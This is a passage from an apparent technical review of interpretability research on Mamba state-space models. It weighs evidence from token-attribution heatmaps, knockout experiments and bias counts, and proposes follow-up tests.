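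A more direct remedy is to make the models equally robust by fine-tuning both on inputs with missing patches or words. This would also meet the standard of Madsen and colleagues, who require training with the same kind of intervention as the test. But the fine-tuned models would differ slightly from the ones whose explanations were in question.

Much of this would take little extra work on ImageNet, because DeiT-Small, the small Vision Mamba, and the code for the matrix methods and MambaLRP are all public. Tests with random rankings and blurred patches would show whether the full-block matrix keeps its lead, and adding AttnLRP would show whether that lead depends on comparing the matrix with a transformer method from 2021.

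## What have these attributions shown about how Mamba models work?

Researchers have used token attributions to look for shortcuts and bias in Mamba models and to see how far back in a text a prediction depends. Most findings rest on heatmaps or counts of highly ranked tokens, without a test of whether the highlighted input mattered. Experiments that block parts of a network while it runs provide more direct evidence. The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict on the importance of the first token.

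### Shortcuts in a photograph and a passkey test

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a possible example of a classifier being right for a bad reason when they compared explanations of Vision Mamba's predictions on ImageNet. In one photograph with a Chinese watermark, MambaLRP marked the watermark as evidence for the predicted class, while the other methods missed it or showed it only in part. Either the classifier used the watermark as a shortcut or MambaLRP assigned the watermark too much relevance. Erasing the watermark and measuring the drop in the logit would show which is true, and pasting it onto other pictures would show how general the effect is. The paper reports neither test, and one picture can't show how often the classifier relies on watermarks.

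The second example comes from a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey among filler sentences such as "The grass is green" and prompted the model to complete the phrase "The passkey is". They placed the passkey at eleven depths in texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. In one text the passkey was 6300, but an irrelevant sentence near the start also mentioned a room 6300. The model produced the right number, but MambaLRP assigned the relevance for the digits 300 to the room number rather than the passkey.

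Ordinary retrieval accuracy counts this answer as a success. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore propose explanation-based retrieval accuracy, which compares the positions of the K most relevant tokens with that of the passkey. They set K to 2 because the most relevant token is usually the one just before the generated token, and the evidence tends to rank second. Suppose the passkey is at position 1,100, the room number is at position 40, and the model is generating token 2,001. If the two most relevant tokens are at positions 2,000 and 40, the answer counts as a miss even though it is correct, because neither token is at the passkey's position.

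This metric depends on accurate attribution. If MambaLRP had assigned relevance to the wrong copy of the number, a retrieval from the right copy would also count as a miss. The two copies have the same digits, so the answer can't show which one the model used. Changing the room number to 6400 would make them distinguishable, but the paper doesn't report this test either.

### Gendered words in biographies

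Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also looked for gender bias in models that identify a medical occupation from a short biography. For each biography they took the five most relevant tokens and counted the gendered words among them. For nurses, female words made up 0.058 of these tokens in the smallest Mamba model, and male words made up none. The table compares the shares of gendered words with those for three transformers:

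| Model | Nurse | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Mamba, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| T5 (base) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 (base) | 0.24 | 0.14 |

A share of 0.24 means an average of 1.2 gendered words in the top five for each biography, and 0.058 means about 0.3. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that both Mamba models depend less on gendered words than the transformers do. But the smaller Mamba model and RoBERTa are tied, since 0.058 rounds to RoBERTa's 0.06. The transformer figures also come from an earlier study, so differences in training or in how the scores were computed could explain part of the gap between the Mamba models and GPT-2.

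Even a share of zero wouldn't prove that gender has no effect. A pronoun could rank sixth, behind five words about nursing, and still raise the logit considerably. Names also indicate gender, but in one nurse's biography the tokenizer splits "Erica" into "Eric" and "a", and a list of gendered words would probably include neither piece. A more informative test would swap "she" for "he", change the name to match, and measure the change in the logit. This would also capture any effect of the pronoun on the selection coefficients, which MambaLRP holds constant.

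### How far back do the relevant tokens lie?

Long memory is one of the main advantages claimed for state-space models. To study it, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave the 130-million-parameter Mamba 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens from HotpotQA, asked it to summarize each one, and had it generate ten tokens per text. For each generated token, they recorded how far back the ten most relevant tokens were. Most were very recent, but others were spread throughout the text. In one example, the model gave 1972 as the year of an album's release, and MambaLRP highlighted dates earlier in the text, including evidence for 1972.

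They compared this with Llama-2 and Llama-3, using a version of LRP for transformers. Llama-3 also favoured recent tokens but drew more on tokens at a middle distance. Llama-2 spread its relevance most evenly of the three, but an even spread can be a symptom of failure rather than a sign of good use of a long context. On texts beyond 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts, Llama-2's output was nonsense, and the tokens with high relevance were mostly line breaks and markers for the start of a text.

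Little can be concluded about the architectures from this comparison, because Llama-3 has 8 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as this Mamba model, and was trained differently. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude only that Mamba does use distant information and that transformers can too.

Even that needs some caution at the longest distances. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested two much larger Mamba models and found that retrieval of a hidden fact collapsed beyond 2,048 tokens, the length used in pretraining. Distant tokens can also rank in the top ten whether or not they help the prediction. The small Mamba's summary of one text of about 8,000 tokens began by saying that a mall "is located in the heart of the city", a generic phrase it could probably have produced without the text. The album example is more convincing because the answer is specific.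 Replacing the distant mentions of 1972 with another year would show whether the prediction depended on them.

### Position in the sequence

Ali and colleagues found that position strongly affects implicit attention in Vision Mamba. When they averaged the class token's row of the implicit attention matrices over the whole test set, patches near the class token had the largest weights. The region of large weights moved with the token between a version of the model with the class token in the middle of the sequence and one with it at an end, so photographers' tendency to place objects in the centre can't fully explain the pattern.

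This is consistent with the formula for the scan's weights, in which every token between a patch and the class token adds another decay. Ali and colleagues suggest using a class token that has no particular place in the image. The result concerns weights rather than contributions, and they didn't test whether the classifier is worse at recognising objects far from the class token. Moving the same object around the picture would be a simple way to check.

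If distance were all that mattered, the first token of a long text would have the least influence on the last. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, argue that it has a special role instead. They treat depth in the network as continuous time t and follow the direction of each token's vector, scaled to length one. In a simplified model where all channels share one step size and one decay rate, the second token moves according to

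$$\frac{dx_2}{dt} = a\,(x_2^\top S\,x_1)\,\big(x_1 - (x_1^\top x_2)\,x_2\big).$$

Here S combines the projections that produce queries and keys, and a is a positive factor that contains the step size and decay. The first token stays fixed while the others move. It receives nothing from other tokens, and its contribution to itself changes only its length, which the normalisation removes.

For example, let $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with S the identity matrix and a = 1. The second token then moves towards the first with velocity 0.6 × (0.64, −0.48) = (0.38, −0.29). If $x_2$ were (−0.6, 0.8), it would move towards the opposite point, (−1, 0). Nguyen and colleagues prove that if S is symmetric and $x_1^\top S x_1$ is positive, then for almost every starting position, all later tokens converge exponentially to $x_1$ or $-x_1$.

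The implicit attention matrices show a first-token effect, at least in Falcon-Mamba-7B. In the first layer, the scan-only weights are spread fairly evenly over the tokens. By layer 60, the largest weights at almost every position are on the first token. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 200 channels per layer and calculated how often each token's weight passed a threshold. The first token's score rose with depth, and its average over layers was higher than any other token's.

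However, it's not clear that the theorem explains these matrices. If all the tokens had converged to the same vector, they would have the same queries, keys and step sizes. Their weights would then differ only because of the decay, and the first token's weight would be the smallest. A more direct explanation might be an unusually large step size at the first token, which would enlarge its key and therefore its weight in every later row. Jiang and Zhang found similarly large step sizes at beginning-of-text markers and line breaks in other Mamba models, and call the phenomenon a state sink. The effect may also vary between models, since *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* plotted the weights of a smaller Mamba model and they clustered near the diagonal.

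### What happens when the flow is blocked?

A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output. To measure effects directly, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, set chosen entries of the implicit attention matrices to zero. They used 672 factual prompts that all the models in the main comparison completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each prompt, they zeroed the entries from certain tokens to the last position, in nine consecutive layers at a time, and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed.

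Blocking the first token had no strong effect in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 or Falcon-Mamba, but it clearly lowered the probability in GPT-2 and nearly all the other transformers tested. Nguyen and colleagues found the large first-token weights in Falcon-Mamba. The two results are compatible if the first token's value is small, if later steps such as the gate suppress its contribution, or if it adds much the same thing to every output. The nine-layer window could also miss an effect spread over more layers. In any case, the bright first column of these matrices is not evidence that the first token determined the answer.

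The subject of the sentence ("Beats Music" in the example) mattered in every model. Blocking it in layers somewhat past the middle of the network lowered the probability of the right answer most, as earlier work had found in transformers. The words that state the relation ("is owned by") mattered in the early layers of GPT-2 but only in the later layers of the Mamba models.

Endy and colleagues then divided the channels into thirds by learned decay rate. Blocking the subject only in the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as blocking it in all channels, while blocking it only in the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect. This is a good reason to be careful with raw attention and rollout, which average the matrices over all channels equally.

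In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the last token's weight on itself in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, almost regardless of its starting value. In Mamba-1, the increase comes from the very last layer. The intervention isn't merely favouring one word, since the answers differ between prompts. The result is hard to explain, and Endy and colleagues leave the question open. Perhaps the information was already present at the last position and the final scan was partly hiding it. If so, the blocked entry counted against the answer, and Mamba-Attribution could not show that because it sets negative values to zero.

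These experiments also have limits. A window of nine layers covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models, so Endy and colleagues recommend smaller windows for those models. Blocking an entry of the scan's matrix also leaves the convolution intact, and information about the subject can still reach the last position through the tokens in between. Most importantly for attribution, Endy and colleagues didn't compute token scores for the same prompts. A natural next step would be to compare MambaLRP's score for each token with the drop from blocking that token, since the facts and the code for both methods are public.

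### Two sets of heads, one effect

Jiang and Zhang's study of the state sink shows the risk of identifying a mechanism from a single signal. In Mamba-2, a head is a group of channels that share a step size. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, they selected 254 heads, about 5% of the total, whose step sizes were unusually large at the beginning-of-text marker. They then silenced these heads and tested whether the model could still retrieve a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text. Its success fell from 30 out of 30 trials to none. When they silenced 254 randomly chosen heads instead, the model still succeeded in all 30.

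Silencing other heads with large step sizes also left retrieval intact, which suggests that the response to the marker distinguished the important heads. In the same control on a Mamba-1 model with 2.8 billion parameters, however, silencing other channels with large step sizes destroyed retrieval just as completely.

So the heads selected using the signal did matter. But a different selection rule produced another set of 254 heads in the Mamba-2 model, only 13 of which were in the first set. Silencing the second set raised the loss on the first eight tokens of a text by 2.40 nats, compared with 1.70 for the first. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so an increase of 1 nat divides that probability by about 2.7.) An explanation that highlighted only the first set would have correctly identified heads that mattered but left out other parts of the mechanism.

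In two Mamba-2 models, Jiang and Zhang removed the part of the step size that depends on the input, leaving only the constant set by the learned bias. This changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. For these heads, an attribution that ignores how tokens change the step size may not lose much. This doesn't extend to Mamba-1, where interventions on the step size raised the loss by up to 3 nats, although one of them was more drastic because it set the whole step size to zero.

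### Attributions in prompts

Wolf and colleagues tested AMPLIFY, which adds explanations to the worked examples in a prompt by pointing out the words that an attribution method ranks highest. A small Mamba model supplied the attributions for the prompts of two larger ones, and the test also included ordinary prompts for comparison. The table shows percentage accuracy in recognising sarcasm (Snarks), answering questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and judging logical arguments (Formal Fallacies).

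| Model and task | Ordinary prompt | With scan-only matrix | With full-block matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, Snarks | 44.54 | 53.11 | 56.15 |
| 1.3B, CommonsenseQA | 52.15 | 53.55 | 54.72 |
| 1.3B, Formal Fallacies | 40.13 | 44.28 | 45.22 |
| 2.8B, Snarks | 48.75 | 58.10 | 60.02 |
| 2.8B, CommonsenseQA | 53.11 | 56.10 | 56.08 |
| 2.8B, Formal Fallacies | 44.67 | 47.80 | 47.86 |

With the full-block matrix, the average gain over ordinary prompts is 6.1 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 9.8%, which doesn't match its table.) The gains are largest on Snarks, where the task is to choose the sarcastic sentence from a pair. With ordinary prompts, both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the improvement may come from handling the task format better.

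The scan-only matrix provides 4.9 of the 6.1 points, even though it did much worse than the full-block matrix in perturbation tests on images. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't seem to require the more faithful attribution. A control with randomly chosen words would show how much of the benefit requires any attribution, but Wolf and colleagues don't report one.
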